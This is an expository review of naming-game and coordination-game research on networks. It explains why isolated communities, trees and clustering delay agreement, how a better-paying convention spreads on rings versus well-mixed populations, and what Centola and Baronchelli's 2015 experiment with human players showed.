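In an example with two groups of 100 agents, Gil's group says "tiko", Hana's group says "mula", and the only link between the groups joins Gil and Hana. Gil has 100 neighbours, 99 of them in Gil's own group, so only about one in 100 of Gil's games is with Hana.

Suppose Hana says "mula" to Gil in one of these games. The game fails, and Gil now knows both names. Gil's next game is almost certainly with a member of the group who knows only "tiko".

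| Gil's role | Name said | Probability | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hearer | tiko | 1/2 | Success: Gil drops "mula" |
| speaker | tiko | 1/4 | Success: Gil drops "mula" |
| speaker | mula | 1/4 | Failure: the hearer, Ivo, now knows both names as well |

Three times out of four, "mula" is gone from the group after one game. Otherwise Gil and Ivo both know it, and each faces the same odds in the next game. The number of agents who know "mula" therefore goes down three times as often as it goes up. It reaches zero after two games on average, long before Gil hears from Hana again.

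For the group to adopt "mula", the word would have to spread to about half its members against these odds. The chance that k agents ever know it at the same time is 2/(3^k − 1), ignoring the rare games between two agents who both know it. That is one in 121 for five agents and about one in 30,000 for ten. In larger groups the word must reach more agents, which is less likely, and this explains why the plateau lengthens with the population when the number of groups stays the same.

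Gil also has about a one in 100 chance of playing Hana again before dropping "mula". If that happens, Gil ends up with only "mula" three times out of four. Gil is then among 99 agents who say "tiko", and soon hears "tiko" again.

Meanwhile, more than 99.9 per cent of all games succeed, although the two names have 100 users each.

### How many outside links it takes

Palombi and Toti (2016), in *Topological aspects of the multi-language phases of the Naming Game*, considered two equally large communities that start with different names and calculated how many links between them are enough to end the split. The key quantity is ν, the ratio of an agent's neighbours in the other community to those in its own.

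Their equations extend the ones for two names in a well-mixed population. C is again the share of agents who know both names, and u is the lead of a community's own name over the other name within that community. Games inside the community enlarge the lead at a rate C × u, as in a well-mixed population. Games with the other community, where the other name leads by the same margin, shrink it at a rate ν(1 + C) × u. The two effects balance when

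C = ν(1 + C), so C = ν/(1 − ν)

The table applies their solution to very large communities. The success rates in the last column follow from the shares in the other columns.

| Outside neighbours per 100 inside | Know only their own community's name | Know both | Know only the other name | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.0% | 1.0% | below 0.1% | 98% |
| 5 | 94.0% | 5.3% | 0.7% | 92% |
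| 10 | 85.2% | 11.1% | 3.7% | 83% |
| 13 | 77.7% | 14.9% | 7.4% | 76% |

Above ν = 0.132, one name takes over both communities. The balanced state still exists between 0.132 and 0.191, but any small difference between the communities grows until both use the same name. Two groups of 100 with a single link between them have a ν of about 0.0001, less than a thousandth of the threshold. The 2006 test therefore separated the communities far more than necessary, since they can keep their own names even if one in ten of an agent's contacts is an outsider.

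The threshold for each pair of communities falls as the number of communities grows, from 0.100 for three to 0.088 for four and 0.069 for six. But an agent then has outside neighbours in several communities, so the split can survive more of them in total. With six communities, it survives up to about 34 outside neighbours per 100 inside ones, spread over five communities that each use a different name.

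Palombi and Toti also let the communities overlap. When two fully connected groups share members, the population settles on one name if more than about 11.5 per cent of all agents belong to both. For communities with hubs, the threshold was 0.087, 0.127 or 0.187, depending on how the outside links were distributed.

### How long the split lasts

All these networks are finite and connected, so the naming game on them is certain to reach consensus eventually, as Palombi and Toti acknowledge. In their simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 agents, chance always ended the split if the runs continued long enough. The split is permanent only in an infinitely large population.

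The time it takes can still be out of reach. Just below the threshold, Palombi and Toti found that it grows in proportion to

exp[N × (0.132 − ν)^1.5]

For ν = 0.11, doubling the population from 1,000 to 2,000 agents multiplies the time to reach agreement by about 27, and doubling it from 2,000 to 4,000 multiplies the time by about 700. On a ring, where agreement is already very slow, each doubling multiplies the time by eight.

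For most purposes, a split between communities is a failure to reach a global convention, even though it would end eventually. On a ring or grid, regions keep merging, so fewer names remain after ten times as long, whereas isolated communities would still have the same names.

The voter model, where agents simply copy each other, has no such state. Palombi and Toti point out that communities cannot stop it from reaching consensus, however isolated they are. Under pure imitation, a single user of a foreign name in a group of 100 has a one in 100 chance of converting the whole group, so about 100 introductions across the bridge are enough on average. In the naming game, agents drop a minority name after one success with the majority name, which protects the group from foreign names and also makes a well-mixed population agree so quickly.

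### Trees and hierarchies

In a tree, exactly one path joins any two agents, so removing any link cuts the network in two. A branch with thousands of agents may have only one link to the rest, like Gil's group. Random networks have few short loops, so most small neighbourhoods in them look like trees, but their long loops connect every large part to the others by many routes.

Dall'Asta and colleagues built a scale-free tree with the Barabási–Albert method, giving each new node a single link. Distances in such a tree are short, growing only with the logarithm of N, but agreement came slowly. The number of extra words in the agents' inventories fell as a power of time, as on a lattice, and regions with a shared name grew steadily. On a comparable network where each new node added four links, the number of words stayed on a plateau and then dropped quickly to its final value.

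Between branching points, a tree consists of stretches of line, on which borders wander at random. Borders stall at branching points, as they do beside a shortcut on a ring, because an agent who takes up a name that only one of its neighbours uses soon switches back. By the same rough rule used for shortcuts, an agent with k neighbours switches back at (k − 1)^2 times the rate of the first switch, which is four times the rate with three neighbours and 81 times with ten.

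Shortcuts link agents all over the network, so they eventually favour the most common name. In a tree, an agent at a branching point also has extra links, but these lead only into the branches behind it, which belong to its own region. They therefore mostly keep the border between regions where it is.

Networks need not be trees to behave like this. Dall'Asta and colleagues found the same slow power law on three networks with many loops:

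- In the first, each new agent links to both ends of an existing link chosen at random.
- The second starts from three agents. At each step, two copies of the whole network join the original, and the agents at the bottom of the copies link to the original's central agent. The network thus grows from 3 agents to 9, 27, 81 and so on.
- The third starts from a triangle. Each new agent goes inside an existing triangle and links to its three corners, which divides it into three smaller ones.

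Each of these networks consists of units nested inside larger units. Distances are short, but a path from one unit to another has to go up and down the hierarchy. Each unit can therefore settle on its own name first, and only contact with other units can then change it. According to Dall'Asta's thesis, regions grow about as fast on these three networks as on a lattice, and more slowly still on the scale-free tree.

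### Triangles

Clustering has a similar but milder effect. An agent's clustering coefficient is the share of possible links among its neighbours that exist, so it is 1 if all of them are linked to each other.

To isolate the effect of clustering, Dall'Asta and colleagues added triangles to networks of 10,000 agents while keeping the average number of neighbours the same. They did this for random networks with an average of six or ten neighbours and for networks with hubs. In both types of network, the agents invented as many names as before but needed less memory. More of them soon settled on a single name each, but the population took longer to reach consensus.

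Triangles help neighbours agree because a name soon comes back to the agent who used it. If Gil tells Ivo a name and Ivo passes it on to another of Gil's neighbours, Gil's next game with that neighbour can succeed. Without triangles, none of Ivo's other neighbours play with Gil.

Links between an agent's neighbours reduce the number of agents it can reach in a few steps. If every agent has six neighbours and there are no short loops, 30 other agents are two steps away. If each agent's neighbours form three linked pairs, each neighbour uses one of its links to connect to its partner, and only 24 agents are two steps away. If seven agents are all linked to each other and to no one else, no agents are two steps away. Dall'Asta and colleagues compare these local links to "wasted" ones, since they don't carry names to other parts of the network.

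In *Naming Game on small-world networks*, Lin, Ren and colleagues studied clustering on rings where each agent has eight neighbours. With probability p, they swapped one end of a link with an end of another, which breaks up triangles without changing how many neighbours each agent has.

They then calculated the memory peak from the same balance of gains and losses as in a well-mixed population. If each agent knows m names and the success rate is S,

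2S(m − 1) = 1 − S, which gives m = ½(1 + 1/S)

In simulations, the success rate at the peak, S, rose linearly with the clustering coefficient c, as S = 0.35c + 0.20. More triangles therefore mean more early successes and shorter lists. The formula gives 1.71 names per agent for p = 0.01 and 2.06 for p = 0.1, compared with 1.74 and 2.02 in the simulations.

Lin and colleagues also found that regions with a shared name grew more slowly when clustering was higher. They attribute this to the difficulty outside names have in entering a densely linked neighbourhood. But the swaps that remove triangles also create long-range links, so the experiment does not show how much of the faster growth at larger p comes from fewer triangles and how much from more shortcuts. The evidence on memory is stronger because it matches a calculation.

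### Many local communities

Lou, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Local communities obstruct global consensus*, simulated networks that combine communities, hubs and many links between groups. Each had 1,000 agents. A share of them, for example half, started out in fully connected communities of equal size. The network then grew step by step until it was complete:

- With probability 0.28, a new agent joined a random community, with two links that favoured well-connected members.
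- With probability 0.11, a community gained two internal links, and with probability 0.04 it lost two.
- With probability 0.57, two new links joined different communities.

Lou and colleagues ran the game 30 times for each setting and stopped each run after 10 million interactions, or about 20,000 games per agent. The table shows some of their results for networks in which half of the agents started in communities.

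| Initial size of a community | Communities | Average neighbours | Average steps between agents | Average number of names at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100 | 7.2 | 3.7 | 1 |
| 18 | 27 | 13.0 | 3.4 | 1 |
| 20 | 25 | 14.6 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| 30 | 16 | 19.0 | 3.2 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 5 | 54.6 | 2.8 | 4.9 |

Agents further down the table have more neighbours and shorter paths, both of which speed up agreement on random networks. Yet consensus first failed in some runs at an initial size of 19, and nearly every community of 30 or more kept its own name. Larger communities are relatively more isolated because they have more internal links, while the number of links between communities depends on how many agents join later and so is about the same in every row.

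When 70 per cent of agents started in communities, failures became common once communities reached 15 members. At 60 and 40 per cent, the sizes were 17 and 20. In all four cases, failure began at nearly the same degree of isolation. The number of links leaving a community, divided by the number of links inside it and by the number of members, was between 0.0081 and 0.0087.

Lou and colleagues compared these networks with random, small-world and scale-free networks that had about the same number of neighbours per agent. The comparison networks all reached consensus, and the random ones were the fastest. A random network with 9.5 neighbours per agent and an average distance of 3.3 steps reached consensus, while a network of seven large communities still had seven names at the end, despite its shorter average distance of 2.7 steps.

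The number of names in these networks had stopped changing long before the cut-off at 10 million interactions, which points to a metastable state. Having several names left at the cut-off would not be enough evidence, because a ring of 1,000 agents would also have several left at that point, though it has no communities.

### Friendships at school

Dall'Asta and colleagues call their own network of 100 groups "somehow artificial". *Naming Game on Adaptive Weighted Networks* (2011) makes the same criticism, because the communities were imposed "by hand". In the 2011 paper's model, agents talk more often to those they have succeeded with before, and stable groups with different names form without being set up in advance.

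Lu, Korniss and Szymanski (2010), in *The Naming Game in Social Networks*, simulated the naming game on real friendship networks taken from a survey of American pupils. The main network joined a high school and a middle school, and had 1,127 pupils with an average of 8.8 friends each. The researchers ran the game 10,000 times from scratch, for about 11 million interactions each time. Only 10 per cent of the runs ended with one name, while 35 per cent ended with two and 55 per cent with three.

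Shortly before the end of a typical run, four names were left, each used mostly by either the black or the white pupils of one school. The two groups in the middle school then settled on a single name, which left three. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that friendships in the middle school were less divided by race.

They also built a small-world network with the same number of agents, average number of neighbours and clustering coefficient (0.067), and it reached consensus. The small-world networks of Lou and colleagues, with coefficients of 0.35 to 0.39, also reached consensus. A population can therefore fail to agree at a low clustering coefficient and agree at a fairly high one. The coefficient measures how often an agent's neighbours are linked to each other, whereas the split depends on whether the network divides into groups with few links between them.

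Splits in the friendship network lasted as long as the simulations did, but outside intervention could easily end them. In a population with three names, Lu and colleagues made some pupils always use one particular name. When they chose the pupils with the most friends, about 1 per cent of the population was enough to bring everyone to that name, and using more than 3 per cent did not speed up the process.

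## A ring and a well-mixed population when one convention pays better

In every case so far, the competing names were equally good, and populations whose agents could meet anyone agreed much faster than populations on a ring. The ring can be faster when one convention pays better and everybody already uses the other. It can then switch to the better convention quickly, while a well-mixed population of the same size keeps the worse one for longer than any society could last.

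### Forty errors or two

The argument comes from Ellison's *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993). Its agents are simpler than those of the naming game, with no inventories and only two options, A and B. Suppose two agents who both use A get 3 each, two who both use B get 2 each, and two who mismatch get nothing. In each period, an agent uses one option with all its partners. It then picks the option with the highest payoff against what those partners just did, without trying to predict what they will do next. With a small probability ε, it errs and picks the other option.

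An agent expects 3x from A and 2(1 − x) from B if a share x of its partners use A, so A is better when x is above 0.4.

In a well-mixed population of 100 agents who all use B, each agent has 99 partners. Forty per cent of 99 is 39.6, so nobody has a reason to switch until 40 others use A. The population therefore moves to A only if at least 40 agents err in the same period. If 39 err, they all go back to B in the next one.

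On a ring where each agent has one neighbour on either side, a single A neighbour makes up half of an agent's partners, which is above the 40 per cent threshold. Suppose two adjacent agents switch from B to A by mistake. Each has the other as an A neighbour, so both keep A. The B users on either side of the pair also have one A neighbour each, so they switch too, and the group grows by two agents per period. It covers a ring of 100 after 49 periods.

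The table gives the average wait, in periods, for these errors to occur among 100 agents.

| Error rate ε | Well-mixed: 40 errors in one period | Ring: two adjacent errors in one period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10^52 | 100 |
| 5% | 10^25 | 4 or 5 |
| 10% | 3 × 10^14 | 1 or 2 |

The difference grows with population size. In a well-mixed population of 1,000, 400 agents must err together for the population to switch to A. A ring of 1,000 switches no more slowly than a ring of 100, because pairs of adjacent errors appear all over it and each pair starts its own region of A. At an error rate of 1 per cent, about half of the agents on a long ring use A after some 83 periods, even if only adjacent pairs of errors count.

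If one agent on a ring of B users switches to A by mistake and all agents revise in every period, the agent that erred sees two B users and returns to B, while its neighbours each see one A user and switch to A. Agents then keep alternating between the two options. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, avoids such cycles by letting agents skip some revisions. A neighbour can then switch to A before the erring agent returns to B, so one error can be enough to move the whole ring to A.

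In that version, if each agent has k neighbours on either side, the waiting time on the ring is at most of order ε^−k, whatever the size of the population. At an error rate of 1 per cent, this is of order 100 periods for k = 1 and 100 million for k = 4, so the ring is fast only when neighbourhoods are very small. A is also hard to dislodge once the ring has settled on it. With 100 agents and k = 1, this takes at least 50 errors.

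Ellison concluded that what a large well-mixed population does depends largely on its history, whereas small neighbourhoods give the better option a realistic chance. Weidenholzer gives the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which many people regard as inefficient. So many people use it that their independent errors are very unlikely to replace it in any reasonable time.

### Replacing a convention or forming one

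The well-mixed population is slow to settle on A only because everyone starts with B. If 100 agents instead choose their first option by coin toss, about 50 start with A, which is more than the 40 needed. At least 40 start with A in about 98% of such cases, and the population then settles on A within two periods, apart from occasional errors.

In the equal-value case, a population without a convention has to make one of many names common, and full mixing helps because a small lead reinforces itself. The main difference here is that B is already established, so the same reinforcement works against any newcomer, however good. Centola and Baronchelli make a similar distinction in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*. They note that earlier work on network structure and speed studied two norms with different payoffs, whereas people in their own experiment could keep proposing new names,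 all worth the same.

On Ellison's ring, the option that spreads is the best reply when half of an agent's neighbours use it. Economists call this option risk-dominant. If a mismatch gives a payoff of zero, the risk-dominant option is always the one with the higher payoff when everyone uses it, but otherwise it may not be.

In one of Weidenholzer's examples, two A users who meet get 3 each, and two B users get 4 each. When an A user meets a B user, the A user gets 2 and the B user gets nothing. A is the safe choice, and it is again the best reply once more than 40 per cent of partners use it. The calculations for the ring and the well-mixed population therefore stay the same, but the ring now moves quickly from the better convention, B, to the worse one, A.

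The result for the mixed population also depends on how people err. With 101 agents and a threshold of 40 per cent, it takes 40 errors to move from B to A and 60 to move back, so in the very long run the population spends nearly all its time at A. Weidenholzer then supposes that A users are dissatisfied and err with probability ε, while B users err only with probability ε^2. The 40 errors needed to reach A are then as unlikely as 80 errors by A users, and only 60 of those are needed to reach B, so B wins in the long run. On a large enough ring, A still wins, because the number of errors needed to start its spread does not grow with the population.

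### Which networks help a better option

Ellison compared only two kinds of network. *The spread of innovations in social networks* (Montanari and Saberi, 2010) extended the comparison to grids, random networks and networks with hubs. Its agents are connected by a fixed network and reconsider their choices at random moments, once per unit of time on average. They usually choose the option that pays more, and the more payoff they would lose by making a mistake, the less likely they are to make it. In Ellison's model, all errors are equally likely. Montanari and Saberi measured the time until every agent uses the risk-dominant option, from the worst possible start, as errors become very rare.

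Their result rests on how costly it is to build up a group of A users. For the game that pays 3 and 2, the cost of a group can be written as

links from the group to outsiders − 0.2 × total number of neighbours of its members

The factor 0.2 is the difference between the two payoffs divided by their sum. The barrier rises when an agent lowers its own payoff by switching to A and falls when switching raises its payoff. The waiting time grows exponentially with the highest barrier on the easiest route from no A users to all A users.

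| Size of the group | Ring, 2 neighbours | Square grid, 4 neighbours | Random network, 4 neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| 25 | −8 | 0 | 32 |
| 100 | −38 | −40 | 122 |

On the ring, only the first agent incurs a loss. On the grid, the loss peaks at 6.4, with seven agents, whatever the grid's size. On the random network, it keeps rising until the group makes up a large part of the population, because even a large group is exposed to outsiders. In a well-mixed population of 100 agents, the peak comes at 40 users of A, which matches Ellison's count.

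Montanari and Saberi's *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models* (2008) describes how A spreads on a grid. If agents adopt A when two of their four neighbours use it, as in the 3-against-2 game, a rectangle of A users stops growing because each agent bordering it has only one A neighbour. But if one of these agents switches by mistake, the agents next to it along that side have two A neighbours, and the rest of the row switches without further mistakes. Errors can also shrink a small rectangle, so A needs a first group above a certain size to spread.

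The 2010 paper proves that the risk-dominant option spreads fast on any network where agents link only to others within a fixed distance, such as a ring or a grid, however small its advantage. On random networks in which everyone has at least three neighbours, and on networks that grow by preferential attachment and so have hubs, the time it takes to spread grows exponentially with the population if its advantage is small enough. The advantage in the 3-against-2 game is small enough for this to happen on a random network with four neighbours per agent. Ellison's explanation therefore needs a correction, because agents' neighbours must be close to one another as well as few in number.

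Long-range links greatly speed up agreement on equally good names but slow the spread of a better one. In Montanari and Saberi's model, these links expose a small group of A users to B users from across the network, and if such links are common enough, the time A takes to spread again grows exponentially with the population. If they are rarer, most agents soon switch to A, and small, densely linked clusters are the last to switch. Clustering helps here, although it slowed agreement on equally good names. *The dynamics of social innovation* (2011) also finds that local clusters greatly speed up the spread of a better option.

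Montanari and Saberi contrast this with models in which an innovation spreads like a disease, where one contact with a user can be enough for someone to adopt it. Long links and hubs speed up the spread there. But in a coordination game, an agent needs enough of its neighbours to have switched already, and a hub needs a great many.

### When the spread is fast on any network

The exponential times apply when errors are very rare. Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, keep the error rate fixed instead and ask how large the payoff gain must be for the network to stop mattering. Everyone starts with B, and one randomly chosen agent at a time revises its choice. If a share x of its neighbours use A, and A pays a fraction α more than B, it picks A with probability

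f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[(1 + α)x − (1 − x)]))

where a larger β means fewer errors. The initial error rate is f(0), the chance that an agent picks A when no neighbour does. At 5 per cent, β is about 2.94.

They prove that if this error rate is at least 5 per cent and the gain is above 83 per cent, the expected time until A reaches half of the population has an upper limit that holds for every network without isolated agents, whatever its size. Agents with more neighbours count for more towards this half. With a gain of 150 per cent, the limit is under 80 revisions per agent. In one of their examples, a new communication technology is twice as good as the old one, people reconsider their choice once a week, and at first one choice in ten is an error. The new technology comes into wide use in less than seven months.

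The proof relies on A gaining users on average whenever at most half the population uses it. In a network where every agent has the same number of neighbours, the share of A users among an agent's neighbours, averaged over all agents, equals A's share of the population. Kreindler and Young take the arrangement of users that is worst for A and show that even then, more agents would pick A next than use it now.

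The 3-against-2 game offers a gain of only 50 per cent, so the guarantee does not cover it. A's payoff would have to exceed 3.66. The formula predicts that in a large well-mixed population with an error rate of 5 per cent, A rises to about 10 per cent of the agents through errors and the few choices they trigger, then stalls. It would grow by itself again only above about 25 per cent, so it can cross that gap only by chance. On a ring or a grid, A does not have to cross the gap in the whole population at once.

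*The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (2020) extends this kind of limit to networks with any distribution of neighbours and to several competing innovations.

### A fitter word in the naming game

The agents in these models see what all their neighbours do. Naming-game agents learn from only one partner at a time, but the spread of a better word also differs in a similar way between a well-mixed population and a line.

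Lanchier gives each word a fitness, and φ is the fitness of A divided by that of B. An agent's fitness is that of the word it knows, or the average of the two if it knows both. When two agents meet, each speaks with probability proportional to its fitness. A speaker who knows both words says A with probability φ/(φ + 1). At the start everyone knows B, and one agent also knows A.

In a large well-mixed population, this agent at first meets only B users. The chance that it speaks is (φ + 1)/(φ + 3). Multiplied by the chance that it then says A, this gives

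φ/(φ + 3)

In that case the B user learns A, and two agents know it. Otherwise the agent drops A. The number of agents who know A therefore tends to grow only if φ/(φ + 3) is above one half, which means φ must be above 3, the threshold mentioned earlier. Lanchier proves that above this threshold A takes over any finite connected network with probability at least 1 − 3/φ, so at least 25 per cent if A is four times as fit.

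On an infinite line, a word that is 5.3 per cent fitter has a positive chance of spreading without end. Lanchier suspects that any advantage would be enough, and that the 5.3 per cent figure only reflects the method of proof. A majority gives no advantage on a line, so a new word has no such advantage to overcome. If A is 10 per cent fitter, a border with one agent who knows both words moves towards the B side about 52 times out of 100. With this drift, the border needs of order N^2 interactions to cross a line of N agents, compared with N^3 without it.

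Lanchier also conjectures that any advantage is enough on every network in which the number of neighbours has a fixed limit. Simulations support this for lattices. The conjecture is less plausible for random networks, because the naming game behaves there much as it does in a well-mixed population, where the threshold is three.

### Twenty people and a safe alternative

All of these results depend on how agents choose, and people may choose differently. Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues tested this in *Coordination on Networks* (2013) with a Stag Hunt, a game in which the better-paid option is also the riskier one. Two players who chose the risky option got 5 each, and two who chose the safe one got 3 each. If their choices differed, the risky player got 1 and the safe player got 4. The risky option therefore pays more only if over two thirds of a player's neighbours choose it.

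Each of four sessions had 20 participants, and each participant always had five neighbours. In the random networks, links could join any two participants. The clustered networks had four groups of five, and each participant was linked to everyone in their own group and to one person in another group. Each session used two networks of each kind, and participants played 30 periods on each network. After each period they saw their own earnings and how many neighbours had picked each option, but not what the neighbours earned.

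Simulated agents who always made the best reply had done much better on the clustered network. When 85 per cent of them began with the risky option, which was the average in the laboratory, the random network ended up with about 31 per cent fewer users of it. (The paper's conclusion gives the opposite direction, but its discussion and its plot of the simulations agree on this one.)

The gap arises because a best-replying agent with five neighbours switches to the safe option when at least two of them play safe. If 15 per cent of agents play safe and neighbours are a random sample, about 16 per cent have at least two safe neighbours and play safe in the next period. The share then rises to 19, 25, 36 and 60 per cent in the following periods. But in a group of five who all choose the risky option, each member has at least four risky neighbours, so all five keep choosing it whatever outsiders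 do.

The participants did not behave like this. In the first period no more than 20 per cent chose the safe option, and nearly everyone soon chose the risky one on both kinds of network, with no significant difference between the networks. People became gradually more likely to choose the risky option as more of their neighbours did, whereas best reply requires a sudden jump at two thirds. They also tended to repeat their last choice, so having two safe neighbours did not usually make them switch to the safe option. When Antonioni and colleagues put this behaviour into their simulations, the predicted difference between the networks disappeared.

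A small effect of the network could easily go undetected in four sessions of 20 people, but a gap as large as the simulations predicted should have been visible. The clustered network did have some effect, since in two of its eight runs at least one group settled on the safe option while another settled on the risky one. Regional conventions therefore formed even though the options differed in value.

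Antonioni and colleagues also describe earlier experiments that came closer to Ellison's prediction. In one, people on a ring mostly settled on the safe option, while groups in which everyone played with everyone more often reached the better-paid one. In another, rings of eight people again settled on the safe option more often than mixed groups did, but many rings still reached the better-paid one. The most common choice in the first period strongly influenced how these games ended.

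## The 2015 experiment with people on three kinds of network

In simulations with equally good names, a well-mixed population agrees quickly, while a ring of the same size stays split into regions for a long time. In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli tested whether groups of people do the same. Every mixed group in their main trials settled on one name. No group on a ring or a random network did, but those groups played for only a fraction of the time that simulated agents need to agree.

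### Naming a face for money

Players signed up online and returned at a set time for a live game. Everyone in a game saw the same picture of a face throughout. Every round, the website paired each player with a randomly chosen neighbour in their network, and the two had 20 seconds to type a name for the face. If the names matched, each player earned $0.50. If not, each lost $0.25, though no balance could drop below zero. Both then saw what the other had typed and moved on to another partner.

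Players did not know how large the group was, how many neighbours they had or which neighbour they were playing, and the screen looked the same on every network. Payments depended only on whether a player matched their current partner. A player who matched in more than one game in three made money, even if the group as a whole disagreed.

The rules differ slightly from the naming game's. Both players name the face at the same time, so neither is the speaker or the hearer, and everyone needs a name for their first round. Players can also type a new name whenever they like.

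Centola and Baronchelli placed players at random in three kinds of network. On the ring, each player had four neighbours, the nearest two on either side. On the random network, each player also had exactly four neighbours, but they could be anywhere in the group. In the mixed groups, anyone could meet anyone.

The 13 main trials involved 480 people. Players completed 25 rounds on average in groups of 24, 30 in groups of 48, and 40 in the group of 96. In a few additional trials with 12 players, the network made no visible difference, as simulations had suggested. On a ring of 12 with four neighbours each, no two players are more than three steps apart.

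### What the groups did

In some groups of 24 on the ring network, players matched in half of their games by round 4. Progress then slowed, and the success rate was no higher than 75 per cent after 25 rounds. Groups on random networks followed a similar course and also stayed at or below 75 per cent.

Mixed groups of 24 did worse at first but much better later. By round 12, more than 60 per cent of the players used the same name, and everyone used it between rounds 20 and 22.

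| Network | Trials with 24 players | Trials with 48 | Trials with 96 | Average share of the most popular name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring, 4 neighbours | 3 | 1 | – | 30% |
| Random, 4 neighbours | 2 | 1 | – | 33% |
| Well-mixed | 3 | 2 | 1 | 96% |

The most popular name never reached more than 45 per cent of the players on any ring or random network.

As in simulations, players on the ring and the random network coordinate more often at first because they soon meet the same partners again. Both networks have 48 links among 24 players, whereas a mixed group of that size has 276 possible pairs. Over 25 rounds, a player with four neighbours meets each of them about six times, while two given players in a mixed group meet about once.

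The mixed groups agreed even though many pairs of members had never played together. After 22 rounds in a group of 24, nearly 40 per cent of pairs have not played together, and after 40 rounds in a group of 96, about two thirds have not.

Agreement in the group of 96 took about as long as in the groups of 24. By the N^0.5 law for rounds in a well-mixed population, it should have taken twice as long. With only one trial of that size, the departure from the law could easily be chance.

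In the groups of 48, players used many different names at first on all three networks. By round 16, one name had become the most common in the mixed group and was replacing the others. On the ring and the random network, a few names replaced the rest, but none reached a majority.

People came up with far more names than the 12 or so that 24 agents would invent. When players could type any name, the groups of 24 produced between 30 and 83 names, and the group of 96 produced 120. Every such trial had more names than players, so people must have kept trying new ones after the first round.

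### Why nobody gains by switching

The 75 per cent ceiling and the small share of the leading name are compatible on a ring. For example, 24 players could settle into four regions of six, each using a different name. The table shows the six players of one region.

| Position in the region | Neighbours with the same name | Average pay per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two in the middle | 4 of 4 | $0.50 |
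| One step further out on each side | 3 of 4 | $0.31 |
| One at each edge | 2 of 4 | $0.125 |

The four borders each cut three of the 48 links, 12 in total, so 75 per cent of games succeed. Each name has a 25 per cent share, close to the 30 per cent that the leading name reached on average. In the real groups, the regions differed in size and some players were still undecided.

Nobody in this arrangement earns more by switching names alone. Even a player at the edge of a region, who has two neighbours using each name, fails half the time with either one. The regions change only when edge players happen to switch, so their borders wander at random, as described for agents on a line.

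In a mixed group, the most common name is the best choice for every player, but players have to infer which name that is from their own games.

### Ruling out other explanations

The players may not have started from equally good options. If many of them thought of the same name when they saw the face, perhaps because a celebrity was in the news, a group could have agreed without its members influencing each other much. Centola and Baronchelli ran two trials, both included in the table, in which 24 players chose from a fixed list of the ten most popular American names for baby girls in 2012. Each player saw the list in a different random order, so position on the screen could not lead them all to the same name. The mixed group and the ring group behaved like the groups that typed their own names.

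This control limits the options to ten and prevents everyone from seeing the same name first on the screen, but it cannot make ten real names equally attractive. The number of names in the other trials is better evidence that there was no obvious favourite. A favourite would also have helped the ring groups agree, and they did not.

Players may also have behaved differently across networks because they had different beliefs about the group. In a survey after five of the trials, players estimated the size of the group and the number of people they had played with. Neither estimate differed significantly between the networks. In the mixed groups, every respondent could name the group's convention, but nobody knew how many people used it.

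### Did people play like naming-game agents?

Centola and Baronchelli also checked individual choices against the model. In 95 per cent of cases, the player entered a name that an agent with the same history of games would have had in its inventory. They then simulated agents who followed the rules 95 per cent of the time and otherwise invented a name or reused one they had discarded. These groups behaved like groups of agents who always followed the rules. Centola and Baronchelli concluded that recent successes guided people more than the whole history of their games.

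The test is strict for players who have just matched, because an agent's inventory then contains only one name. It is loose for players who have failed many times, because their inventory may contain a dozen names and choosing any of them counts as a fit. Once a mixed group has agreed, almost any sensible rule also predicts that people will repeat the name that works. The 95 per cent figure therefore shows that people's choices are compatible with the model, but other models could fit them equally well.

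### Thirty rounds out of 180

Centola and Baronchelli report in their main text that global conventions "never emerged" on random networks, which is true of the time the players had. In their supplement, they simulated 48 agents on each network, first for 30 rounds and then until consensus.

The mixed population agreed within the 30 rounds that people could play. On the random network, small groups of agreeing agents competed for about 120 rounds. One name then took over, and the population reached consensus by round 180. Larger random networks show the same late jump. On the ring, two names were left after about 300 rounds. The lead changed twice before one of them won, after more than 1,000 rounds.

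People on the random network thus stopped after about a sixth of the time the simulated agents needed. The 48-player trial on that network was shorter than the others of its size, so its curve is missing from the paper's comparison at round 24. The simulated agents had not agreed at that point either.

The table scales the simulated times for 48 agents using the supplement's growth laws, in which the number of rounds grows as N^0.5 on the random network and N^2 on the ring.

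| Players | Random network | Ring | Rounds people played |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | about 130 | about 250 | 25 |
| 48 (simulated) | about 180 | more than 1,000 | 30 |
| 1,000 | about 820 | more than 430,000 | – |

These figures are rough because each simulated time seems to come from a single run and consensus times on a ring vary widely. Still, even in the smallest groups, the players would have needed several times as many rounds on either network.

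The ring and the random network therefore ended with similar shares, 30 and 33 per cent, although they would probably have diverged if the experiment had run longer. The two networks are also fairly similar at this size. Two players on the ring of 24 are 3.4 steps apart on average, compared with a little over two on the random network. With 1,000 players, the average would be about 125 steps on the ring and about five on the random network.

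Centola and Baronchelli limit their conclusion about both networks to the timescales they could observe, and they predict that a random network would eventually behave differently from a ring and more like a mixed group. The experiment supports the claim that random networks with four neighbours take longer than mixed groups to agree, but not the stronger claim that people on random networks keep regional conventions.

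A longer game could test the prediction. At 20 seconds a round, 180 rounds take at most an hour of play, plus time spent waiting for partners, but the ring would need more than five and a half hours. Centola and Baronchelli say they kept the games short because the design relied on every player staying engaged until the end.

### How much 13 trials can show

The players in a group influence each other, so each trial counts as one observation, and the experiment has 13 observations, not 480. That is enough for the main comparison because the gap is wide. The six mixed groups averaged 96 per cent, and none can exceed 100, so even the lowest must have been above 70 per cent. The highest of the other seven was 45 per cent. If the network made no difference, the mixed groups would take the top six places by chance only once in 1,716 times. The paper's test, which compares the mixed groups with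 the other seven, gives a probability below 1 per cent.

The trials provide much less evidence for comparing the ring with the random network. With four groups on one and three on the other, even a perfect separation of the results would happen by chance about 6 per cent of the time, counting both directions. A test of this kind therefore could not have shown a statistically significant difference between them.

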